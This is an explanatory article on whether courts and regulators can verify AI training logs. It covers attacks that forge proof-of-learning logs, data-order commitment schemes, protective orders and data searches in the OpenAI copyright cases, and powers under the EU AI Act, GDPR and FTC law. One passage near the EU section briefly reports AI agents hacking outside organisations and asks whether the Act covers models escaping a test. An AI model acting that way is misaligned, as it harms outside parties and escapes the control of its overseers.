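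The check depends on setting the tolerance correctly. Suliman and colleagues describe a case in which a verifier measures noise of about 10⁻⁸ on its own chip and adopts that as its limit. An honest developer who trained on another type of chip could then fail, because the noise between the two chips can reach 10⁻⁶. If the verifier loosens the limit a hundredfold to be fair to that developer, a forger gets the same extra room.

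### When a thief forges the log

Researchers have also attacked proof of learning in its original use, ownership disputes. In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues point out that the verifier relies on training settings the prover reports, uses a fixed tolerance, and chooses segments by a rule the prover knows. A thief acting as the prover can exploit these weaknesses by inventing a chain of checkpoints from a random start to the stolen weights, with each step small enough to pass as noise. The thief can also arrange the log so that the verifier replays only the parts that will pass.

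Fang and colleagues, three of whom helped design proof of learning, argue that the problem is manageable. They recommend using the hashes and timestamps the original scheme allowed for, and letting the verifier rather than the prover decide how often to save checkpoints. One published attack failed on a standard image dataset when checkpoints were saved every 10 steps instead of every 100. Fang and colleagues also suspect that the attackers forged and checked their logs on the same machine, because the reported noise was a tenth of the expected level.

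In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in the replay schemes. They also broke a newer type of check that looks only at statistics of the checkpoints. Their own check needs no training data. The verifier uses a stretch of the log to compute artificial data that would have moved the weights along the same path, then trains new models on that data and tests them on a small set of real examples. Checkpoints from real training carry information about the real data, so the models derived from them should do fairly well, and models derived from invented checkpoints should do worse. If several people claim to own the model, the verifier accepts the claim whose log leads to the most accurate models.

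This method might suit a verifier who can't receive the training data under privacy law. It would not help someone who suspects the real owner of hiding an item, because an owner who rewrites a log keeps the genuine checkpoints. Like proof of learning, it also assumes that the cheater wants to use less compute than training takes.

### What a forged log is worth in court

Kong and colleagues argue that nobody can "go-to-court" with the result of a membership test, because the accuser would have to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt and a plausible log without the item is enough to create that doubt. Baluta, in a talk on *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, likewise asked for an algorithm that could settle artists' class actions "beyond reasonable doubt".

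But proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction. Copyright class actions and most privacy lawsuits are civil cases, which generally require less proof. An English claimant has to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, and an American one usually by a preponderance of the evidence. Both mean showing that the claim is more likely true than not, so a developer can raise a reasonable doubt and still lose.

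How much a log should count depends on how easily a guilty developer could have produced it. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the item was used) / P(evidence if it was not)

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a test for traces of marked text that a publisher has planted in its own material. In one setting, with a model of 7 billion weights, the test detected 73.4% of the models that had trained on marked text and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. A positive result makes the odds that a model trained on marked text about 73 times higher. If a court had put the chance at 2% before the test, a positive result would raise it to about 60%, which is enough for a civil claim but far too little for a criminal conviction.

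Now the developer produces a log without the item. If any guilty developer could forge such a log, guilty and innocent developers are equally likely to have one, so the probability stays at 60%. If a guilty developer would succeed only one time in ten, the log divides the odds by ten and the probability falls to about 13%. Easy forging is therefore worst for honest developers, because it makes their true logs worthless as evidence. These figures assume that an innocent developer's log always passes, and judges rarely do such sums explicitly.

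Claimants still have to prove every part of their case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Getty's main claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion largely fell away because Getty could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. A log that identified the machines used might have settled where it happened.

Kong and colleagues also say that how the developer made the log does not matter, since the log only has to show that the model could have come from other data. A court would want to know whether the developer is claiming that the log records what happened. If the developer makes that claim about a forged log, it is knowingly giving the court false evidence, which is a crime in England, the United States and most other legal systems, even in a civil lawsuit. A former employee or an old backup could expose the forgery.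 If the developer admits that the log is hypothetical, the other side will ask for the real one.

### Fixing the data order before training

A dated hash of the finished log stops a developer from rewriting it after a complaint arrives. But a developer who expects complaints can falsify the log before hashing it, because Kong and colleagues' software can find replacement batches during training.

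Choi and colleagues deal with this by taking away the developer's choice of batches. Before training, the developer computes

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ means joining the values end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can train several times on the same data. The result, s, is the seed that public random number generators turn into the run's starting weights and data order. The verifier can later recompute the seed from r and the hashes of the items, and check that the log starts with the right weights and uses the data in the right order.

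Suppose the developer later wants to remove one book. Removing its hash changes the input to the outer hash, which then gives an unrelated seed. The new seed changes the starting weights and the order of all the other items. But the saved checkpoints came from the old order, so the memorization test would show that the model had not learned its documents in the new order. To pass the test, the developer would need a false dataset whose seed reproduced the old order. Trying every value of r gives about 4 billion attempts for each dataset, while even 20 items have more than 2 quintillion possible orders.

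The developer can't easily plan the forgery in advance either, because a stand-in document has to imitate the hidden one at the weights of a particular step, and the developer has to fix the dataset before knowing those weights. Choi and colleagues know of no way to construct data that would work across many possible runs. Their scheme is a heuristic without a full proof, and their argument treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. The test identifies only which segment an item belongs to, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

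The biggest gap is extra data, which the memorization test also misses. A developer can commit to a clean dataset and train on it in the required order, but also train on an unlisted book. Everything on the list is still where it should be. If the extra data would move the weights suspiciously far, the developer can hide this by skipping a similar amount of listed data. The verifier would have to replay the right segment to find the extra data, which leaves a small publisher or a single patient with little protection.

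The scheme also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. The developer can't hash this data beforehand because it doesn't exist until the model produces it. Choi and colleagues allow for ordinary data that arrives in large instalments, with a new seed for each. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of the later training of language models, but the scheme could still cover the earlier stage, where most of the books and web pages enter.

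Even when cryptography replaces the trusted verifier, it matters whether the developer commits to a model before seeing the audit's test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who sees the test data first can choose training data that gives the model over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on fresh examples.

### Why secrecy does not settle the matter

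A duty of secrecy solves the problem of who may read the log, but it doesn't show whether the log is true. Unless the developer made suitable commitments in time, even an honest judge with access to every file may be unable to tell a true log from a good forgery, because both would contain real documents that reproduce real checkpoints.

Once a model has been trained with an ordinary seed, it is too late to derive its starting weights and data order from the dataset. The verifier would have to examine the procedure as well as the log, as Thudi and colleagues recommend. That could mean comparing the log with download records and backups, reading the code that assembled the dataset, and questioning the people who ran that code. A verifier who depends on the developer's goodwill may not be able to do any of this.

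## Can a court act as the verifier?

A court does not need the developer's goodwill, because a judge can order a company to produce its records, make its engineers answer questions under oath, and punish anyone who destroys or leaks evidence. Lawyers have already used these powers to inspect OpenAI's training data in a group of American copyright lawsuits, which are probably the closest thing so far to a test of the proposal. But the lawyers only searched the data, and nobody replayed any of the training.

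### Who would do the checking

Kong and colleagues suggested a judge or a juror as the verifier. A judge could read a log in private, but few judges would know how to replay a segment or have the chips to do it. Jurors are in a worse position, since they decide on the evidence the parties present at trial and may not investigate for themselves. The court would need help from someone with technical skills.

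Under Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert witness whom the parties agree on or whom the judge chooses. The expert has to consent and must tell both sides what they find. Either side can question the expert under oath before the trial and cross-examine them at it, and both can still bring their own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge decides. Such an expert could replay a log without showing the accuser the data. But a developer whose log failed would want to know which steps had failed, and an accuser whose book didn't turn up would want to know how the expert had looked for it. It is hard to cross-examine someone about data you haven't seen, so each side's own experts would probably end up seeing some of it.

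A judge can also appoint a special master, under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, to do part of the judge's work. The parties don't have to consent if the work comes before or after the trial and no available judge in the district can do it effectively and in time. A master can give orders and impose most penalties, but can only recommend punishing a party for contempt of court. If a party objects to a master's finding of fact, the judge normally decides it anew. Without consent, a master can't make trial findings on an issue that a jury will decide, so a master couldn't decide the final question in many copyright cases. But a master could run the inspection by choosing the segments to replay, supervising the computers, and ruling immediately on disputes over software.

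Each side usually hires its own experts. The accuser's experts have a strong incentive to examine the log closely, but they work for the developer's opponent, so the developer would be very reluctant to trust them with the log. Courts try to make sharing it safe with a protective order.

### How a protective order works

In an American lawsuit, each side must show the other its relevant evidence before trial, a stage called discovery. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge limit discovery for good cause by issuing a protective order, which might, for example, let a company reveal a trade secret only in a specified way. The parties usually write the order and the judge signs it.

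In March 2025, Judge Ona Wang signed the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) in a case that authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The order has several grades of confidentiality. A party's own employees can see material marked "confidential" if they need it for the case, and most of them must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Material for "attorneys' eyes only" goes mainly to outside lawyers, designated in-house lawyers, experts and the court. In-house lawyers can't see contracts with third parties without permission.

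The tightest rules cover source code, the text of a company's programs. The code stays on a computer with no network connection, normally at the offices of the company or its lawyers. The other side's outside lawyers and at most three outside experts may inspect it. They must give five business days' notice and leave their phones and cameras outside, and the company may watch them from outside the room. They can type notes but can't copy any code into them. They can ask for printouts of up to 50 consecutive pages, but must keep them locked up and can't send them over a network.

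Before an expert sees any material in the stricter grades, the party hiring them must check their background and declare that they have never worked for the company that supplied the material, and have never worked for or advised a direct competitor. The order defines a direct competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public. These conditions exclude most people who have trained a large commercial model and would therefore know how to replay the training. The party can still propose such a person if it explains why they do not meet the conditions. The company then has ten days to ask the judge to forbid it.

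Recipients may use the material only for the lawsuit. Within 60 days after the case and any appeals end, they must return or destroy it and certify that they have done so, although they can keep archive copies of court papers and expert reports. The duty of secrecy continues after the case, and a judge can punish a wilful breach as contempt of court, by a fine or prison.

The order gives less protection to the people whose data is in the evidence. If a company has promised someone by contract to keep their information confidential, it has to notify them before handing it over, and they have 14 days to object. A person whose medical record was picked up by a web crawler has no such contract, so nobody has to tell them. If personal identifying information leaks, the order requires whoever held it to notify the party that supplied it immediately, but doesn't require anyone to notify the person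 it identifies.

Who can see confidential material depends a good deal on what the parties negotiate. In the news organisations' cases, the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets each side name up to five in-house lawyers to see attorneys'-eyes-only material, provided they take no part in competitive or editorial decisions. Microsoft also agreed to show its attorneys'-eyes-only documents, other than those about licensing, to four named people at The New York Times, including its publisher, A.G. Sulzberger. Wang (2025) recorded in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* that by July 2025 the news organisations and OpenAI were disputing OpenAI's use of the attorneys'-eyes-only label.

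European Union law has a similar tool for a narrower set of cases. Under Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, a court can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing, and can publish its judgment with the secrets removed. The people involved must keep the secret even after the case ends. The court has to admit at least one individual from each party as well as the lawyers, so it can't limit access to lawyers alone, as an American court can. Article 9 applies only to lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, so it doesn't cover an author suing for breach of copyright. Germany extended the protection to other civil cases in April 2025. Courts in much of continental Europe also rely more on experts they appoint themselves, which is closer to what Kong and colleagues had in mind.

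### Searching OpenAI's training data

The OpenAI litigation began in 2023, when the Authors Guild and then The New York Times sued the company for training its models on their work without permission. A dozen similar cases ended up before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Wang has handled the main disputes over evidence.

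The first inspection came in a separate California case brought by the writers Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay. In September 2024 they agreed on inspection terms with OpenAI. According to Futurism, the company had never before let an outsider view its training data. The writers' representatives would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer without internet access. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reported that the representatives had to show identification and sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and that they could not copy any of the data into their notes.

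The New York Times had asked that February for a list of every item in OpenAI's training datasets. Most of what is known about what followed comes from a motion filed in July 2026 by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of news organisations that includes the Times. The motion gives only their side, and parts of it are blacked out. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told Wang that the company had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. They proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops on which the news organisations could search the datasets themselves, and Wang ordered OpenAI to set it up.

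In the first week, the news organisations counted nearly a dozen disruptions. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours on two virtual machines (simulated computers), according to Austin (2024). Then, on November 14, OpenAI engineers erased all the programs and search results on one of them. In a letter to the judge, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the lawyers said they had "no reason to believe" that this was deliberate. The two sides then negotiated for another three months over searches that OpenAI would run itself. Even if the erasure was an accident, it could happen only because the party under suspicion controlled the machines that held its opponents' work. A special master in charge of the machines would have removed that risk.

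Authors suing Anthropic, another AI developer, negotiated more detailed terms in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). The computer would come with the programming language Python and a few standard packages for handling tables, numbers and text, and Anthropic would add any tools the inspectors reasonably needed to view and search the data. To take an excerpt away, an inspector would save it to a special folder, and Anthropic would have five business days to supply a copy or object. Courts can go further than inspection. By February 2025, a California court had ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete training dataset, under a security protocol that the parties filed under seal, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training Data* by the law firm Debevoise (2025).

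None of these published accounts mentions rerunning any training steps, and a computer like the one in the Anthropic protocol could not have rerun a large model's training. The accusers didn't need to rerun training because they were trying to show that their work was in the data. A developer has no reason to plant a stranger's articles in its own dataset, so finding them there is strong evidence. Only a developer who wants to prove that a work was absent needs to show that the dataset is complete and that the model trained on it, because a failed search proves little otherwise. No one in these cases seems to have attempted this.

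### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The biggest privacy dispute was over ChatGPT conversations. These conversations, which the court papers call "output logs", record how people used a finished model, not how OpenAI trained it. The news organisations wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT repeated their articles.

In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all conversations it would otherwise delete. Stein upheld the order in June, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) gives one of his reasons: it was fair to infer that some users deleted conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That October, both sides agreed to the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the duty to keep new conversations as of September 26.

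The news organisations had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample, proposing instead to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the news organisations. When Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, with names and similar details removed, it appealed to Stein. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of November 24, OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. A second *Memorandum of Law* (2025), in December, added that private information can remain even after identifying details are removed. The News Plaintiffs (2025) had already told Wang that the privacy concern was a pretext for withholding evidence.

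Wang took the privacy concern seriously but found the safeguards sufficient. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three she relied on: the court had cut the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and the protective order covered what remained. PYMNTS quotes her as writing that the case had "multiple layers of protection" because so much of the evidence was sensitive. She also thought that conversations unrelated to the news organisations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence.

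Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, and rejected the argument that they would invade users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had cited a wiretap case, but Stein considered the privacy interest here weaker because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. That reasoning would not apply to a training log, since people whose data was scraped, such as a patient whose photograph ended up in the dataset, never gave it to the developer.

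The court did not approve every request. Susskind (2026) notes in *Discoverability of AI Data* that Wang refused to make The New York Times hand over records of its own use of AI. She found the records irrelevant to the central issue and estimated that reviewing the more than 80,000 entries would take the Times over 1,300 hours and cost over a million dollars.

The news organisations won the order but didn't immediately get usable evidence. In December 2025, OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A more readable version arrived on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for collecting evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it had installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times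 Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### The sanctions motion and the fair use ruling

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They alleged that the company had hidden for two years that it could search, and had already searched, its training data and stored conversations for their work. They said that OpenAI, in an internal project called Giraffe, had built the search tools and by June 2023 had assembled 78 million conversations with the identifying details removed. They also accused it of deleting billions of conversations, some after Wang ordered it to keep them, and of replacing about a tenth of the agreed sample.

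They learned about the searches from an OpenAI witness in April 2026, during a second round of questioning held after the period for collecting evidence had closed. Wang had ordered the second round because she found that OpenAI's objections and the witness's answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the first.

The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to accept as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduces their work. They also want the jury told of these findings, and their costs paid. In August, OpenAI responded that they were trying to "rewrite history" and win without proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI also said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. Wang set the two sides a deadline in July to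 propose a timetable for their arguments, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). She does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

If the allegations are true, they show how much a court depends on the party it is examining. Wang arranged the sandbox after OpenAI said it had no efficient way to search the data. She had no engineers of her own to check this, so it was left to the other side's lawyers, who took about a year and a half to find out.

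In September 2026, both sides also asked Stein to decide, without a trial, the larger question of whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. The US government has backed OpenAI and Microsoft (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6 and had not ruled by mid-November. If he decides that the training was fair use, the question of which works were in the data will matter much less to these copyright claims. Disputes over privacy and licences would remain.

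The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Kong and colleagues had named as a possible trusted third party, filed one of the briefs supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, so it could hardly serve as the neutral verifier in this case.

### The TRAIN Act

A bill in the US Congress would let copyright owners demand training records without suing first. Senator Peter Welch introduced the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act in 2024 and again in July 2025, this time with senators from both parties. Two House members introduced a version in January 2026, but the bill has not become law.

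Under the bill, an owner would swear to a good-faith belief that a developer had trained on their work. The clerk of a federal court would then issue a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The developer would have to supply copies of the owner's works that it had used, or records that identify them with certainty. The owner would have to keep this material confidential. If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless the developer could show otherwise.

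Copyright owners could ask only about their own works, so the subpoena would expose little of other people's private data. But the developer would do the searching, and nobody would check its answer. A developer could appear to comply by replying that it had found nothing, and the owner would still have no log to replay. The bill also offers little to patients, who rarely own the copyright in their medical records.

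### Could a court order a replay?

American rules seem to allow a court to act as the verifier. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's electronic records, and replaying a segment of training is plausibly a test. The judge would have to find the cost proportionate to the case. Renting thousands of chips for a few days might be justified in a dispute over 10.8 million works, but it would not be in a dispute over one photograph. Srivastava and colleagues' scheme would keep the court's own costs low, but someone would still have to pay for the accuser's full second training run.

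Wang's safeguards would protect a training log less well than they protected the conversations. Removing names from the training text would change the batches, so the replay would no longer match the checkpoints. A small sample of segments also wouldn't be enough to show that one book is missing. Protection would therefore depend mostly on the protective order, which people sometimes violate.

A court may also get involved too late to preserve the evidence. A company's duty to keep evidence normally begins when it should expect a lawsuit, and a judge can't order it to produce checkpoints it routinely deleted years earlier. Even when a company loses electronic evidence it should have kept, Rule 37(e) allows the judge to tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The authors suing OpenAI have said they will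 file a separate motion over the alleged destruction of data related to books.

Secrecy is harder to maintain as a case approaches judgment. Under the authors' protective order, nobody may presume that the court will seal protected material once a party files it, and the judge must make specific findings to keep it from the public. Using it at trial requires a separate agreement. There is good reason for this, since outsiders can judge a court's fairness only if they can see what it relied on. But the passages of a log that decide a case are the most likely to come up in open court.

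The cost alone rules out this route for most people. Before asking for sanctions, the news organisations had gone through at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences, and their experts had flown across the country to use the sandbox. A large newspaper can pay for that, but a patient who wants to know whether a model was trained on their file almost certainly can't.

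## Can a regulator act as the verifier?

A patient who can't afford to sue a developer can usually complain to a regulator for free. A regulator can also investigate without a complaint and build up a staff who know the subject. Several regulators already have powers that could give them access to training logs, and the law binds their staff to secrecy. But none appears to have replayed any part of a training run.

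### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can request the technical documents that a developer has to keep, along with "any additional information" it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The technical documents describe the training data only in outline, such as where it came from, how the developer filtered it and how many items it contains. To get a training log, the Commission would have to request it as additional information and state the purpose of the request. A developer that supplies false or incomplete information risks a fine.

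If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission can appoint independent experts for this work and request access to the model, including source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, that access can include the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off software that would record what the evaluators do. That would help in checking a log, because a developer who could watch the evaluators might guess which documents they suspected.

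These rules don't quite provide for a replay. They mention weights, code and hosting computers, but not training data, old checkpoints or the chips used for training. The list is open-ended, and the developer must give access to every element of the model that the evaluation needs, but whether training data counts as such an element is debatable. The Commission would probably do better to request the data and checkpoints under Article 91 and the weights and code under Article 92.

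The Act is less useful to someone with a copyright complaint. Developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The AI Office checks that they do, but according to recital 108 it should do so without "a work-by-work assessment of the training data". A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book would still have to go to court.

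*Article 78*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, imposes a duty of secrecy on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts owe the same duty and must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires secrecy even after the job has ended.

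When the Commission chooses an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer under investigation can object to the choice. These rules are looser than the protective order in the authors' case against OpenAI, which normally excludes anyone who has ever worked for a direct competitor. The looser rules make it easier to find someone who knows how to replay a large training run, but that person may be less neutral.

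A person who complains to the Commission doesn't get to see the log. If the Commission moves towards a fine, it has to give the developer access to its file. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts, who sign terms similar to a protective order, can see unredacted documents that contain other people's secrets. Since the developer already has its own log, this exposes much less private data than an American lawsuit would. But the person who complained has no way to challenge the search. If the AI Office searched for a patient's medical record under a misspelled name, the patient would probably never find out.

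Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025, and Articles 91 and 92 since August 2, 2026, according to the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations.

### Inspections under the 2026 amendment

*Article 74* of the EU AI Act gives national authorities "full access" to the datasets used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. This is the Act's clearest right to see training data, but the authorities will have few requirements to check the data against until the rules for those systems start. The EU delayed those rules in a July 2026 amendment, often called the Digital Omnibus. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they now start on December 2, 2027,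 or on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials can enter the company's premises, copy its data, seal its records and question its staff. They can also appoint outside auditors and order the company to keep data it might otherwise delete, which could preserve checkpoints that would be gone before a court could act. A company faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses an inspection.

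However, the inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and the largest American developers do most of their training elsewhere, so the AI Office would have to order those developers to provide remote access. The new powers apply to AI systems, while a training log belongs to the underlying model, so a developer might dispute whether the powers cover it.

So far the AI Office has asked only for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers about security and outside testing. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of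 their training data or had ignored informal questions. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Those requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. None of these accounts mentions a request for a training log. The AI Office is still trying to get the required summaries, so it is a long way from replaying segments.

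### Data protection authorities

The patient's best option in Europe is probably the data protection authority that each EU country has under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 58, an authority can demand any information it needs from a company, audit the company, and access all the personal data relevant to its work. It can also enter the company's premises and examine its computers, subject to national rules on searches. A company that refuses access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2018 and cover any log containing personal data, which includes almost any log of training on web pages.

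Article 54 requires each authority's members and staff to keep confidential information secret during and after their term of office. Article 52 requires the authority to act with complete independence and take no instructions from anyone, including the government. A person can complain to the authority for free, and can go to court if it doesn't respond within three months.

Authorities have used these powers to investigate AI training, mainly to check whether the developer had a legal basis for using the data. In March 2023 Italy's authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether the social network X could use Europeans' public posts to train its Grok models. The European Data Protection Board,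 which brings the national authorities together, advised them in its *Opinion 28/2024* on how to assess a developer's claim that a model contains no personal data. They should examine the developer's documents and test whether anyone can extract personal data from the model. If the training was unlawful, they may be able to order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model.

As in the copyright cases, an authority would need a replay only if it had searched the data, found nothing and still doubted that the developer had shown it everything. Complaints against a company with its main European office in Ireland usually go to the Irish authority, so that authority would have to do the replay for much of the continent.

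### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A training log could be central to such a case if, for instance, a company promised customers that it wouldn't train on their files and then trained on them anyway. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that requires a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or send people to testify. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

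The Federal Trade Commission has already dealt with misused training data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand that the agency had sent to OpenAI, asking what data the company had used to train its language models and how it had obtained it. The demand asked for a description of the training data, which contains much less information than a training log.

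In October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic new demands focused on safety. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects the demands with growing public concern about the most advanced models. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The reported topics do not include training records, though the documents on privacy policies might lead the agency to ask for them.

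### Secrecy in American agencies

Several laws would protect a log held by the FTC. Under the FTC Act, the agency generally can't disclose material it obtains through an investigative demand without the company's consent. It can still use the material in its own legal proceedings, share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, and give it to Congress. An FTC employee who makes information public without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

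Under the Trade Secrets Act, any federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The company can't sue under the Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), but it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. The Act mostly protects business information. It was written with federal staff in mind, so an agency that hired outside engineers to replay a log would also need to bind them by contract.

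The public can request federal agencies' records under the Freedom of Information Act, but material from an FTC investigative demand is exempt. For other agencies, the Act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An agency that wants a developer's log should therefore give that assurance in writing. The sixth exemption covers medical and similar files whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy, so it would protect many of the people in the data even if the developer didn't object to the release.

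### When the government breaks its promise

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) dealt with changes to a government's secrecy rules. To sell pesticides in the United States, Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental research to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The research had cost the company more than $23.6 million. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the Supreme Court divided the research by when Monsanto had submitted it.

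Before October 1972, Monsanto had no legal guarantee of secrecy and no good reason to expect it. For the next six years, a company could mark its research as a trade secret, and the EPA could not disclose it or use it to judge a competitor's application without the company's permission. The Court held that Monsanto had a property interest in this research, based on state trade secret law and the government's promise of secrecy. If the EPA broke that promise and the research lost value, that could be a "taking" of property, for which the US Constitution requires compensation. After September 1978, companies knew in advance what a new law allowed the EPA to disclose, and those that applied anyway had accepted those terms.

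A regulator that promised to keep a training log secret and then published the developer's data mix could therefore owe the developer a lot of money, which gives the government a reason to keep its word. But the Court would not stop the EPA from using the research, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. Compensation may satisfy a company that has lost an advantage, but a patient whose medical file becomes public has usually lost no trade secret and would have to rely on privacy law. The decision also lets a legislature avoid owing compensation by announcing weaker secrecy protections before companies submit anything, at least where the companies get something valuable in return, such as permission to sell a product.

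### California's public summaries

California chose public disclosure over confidential inspection. Its law AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of items, and the period when they collected the data. They must also state whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets.

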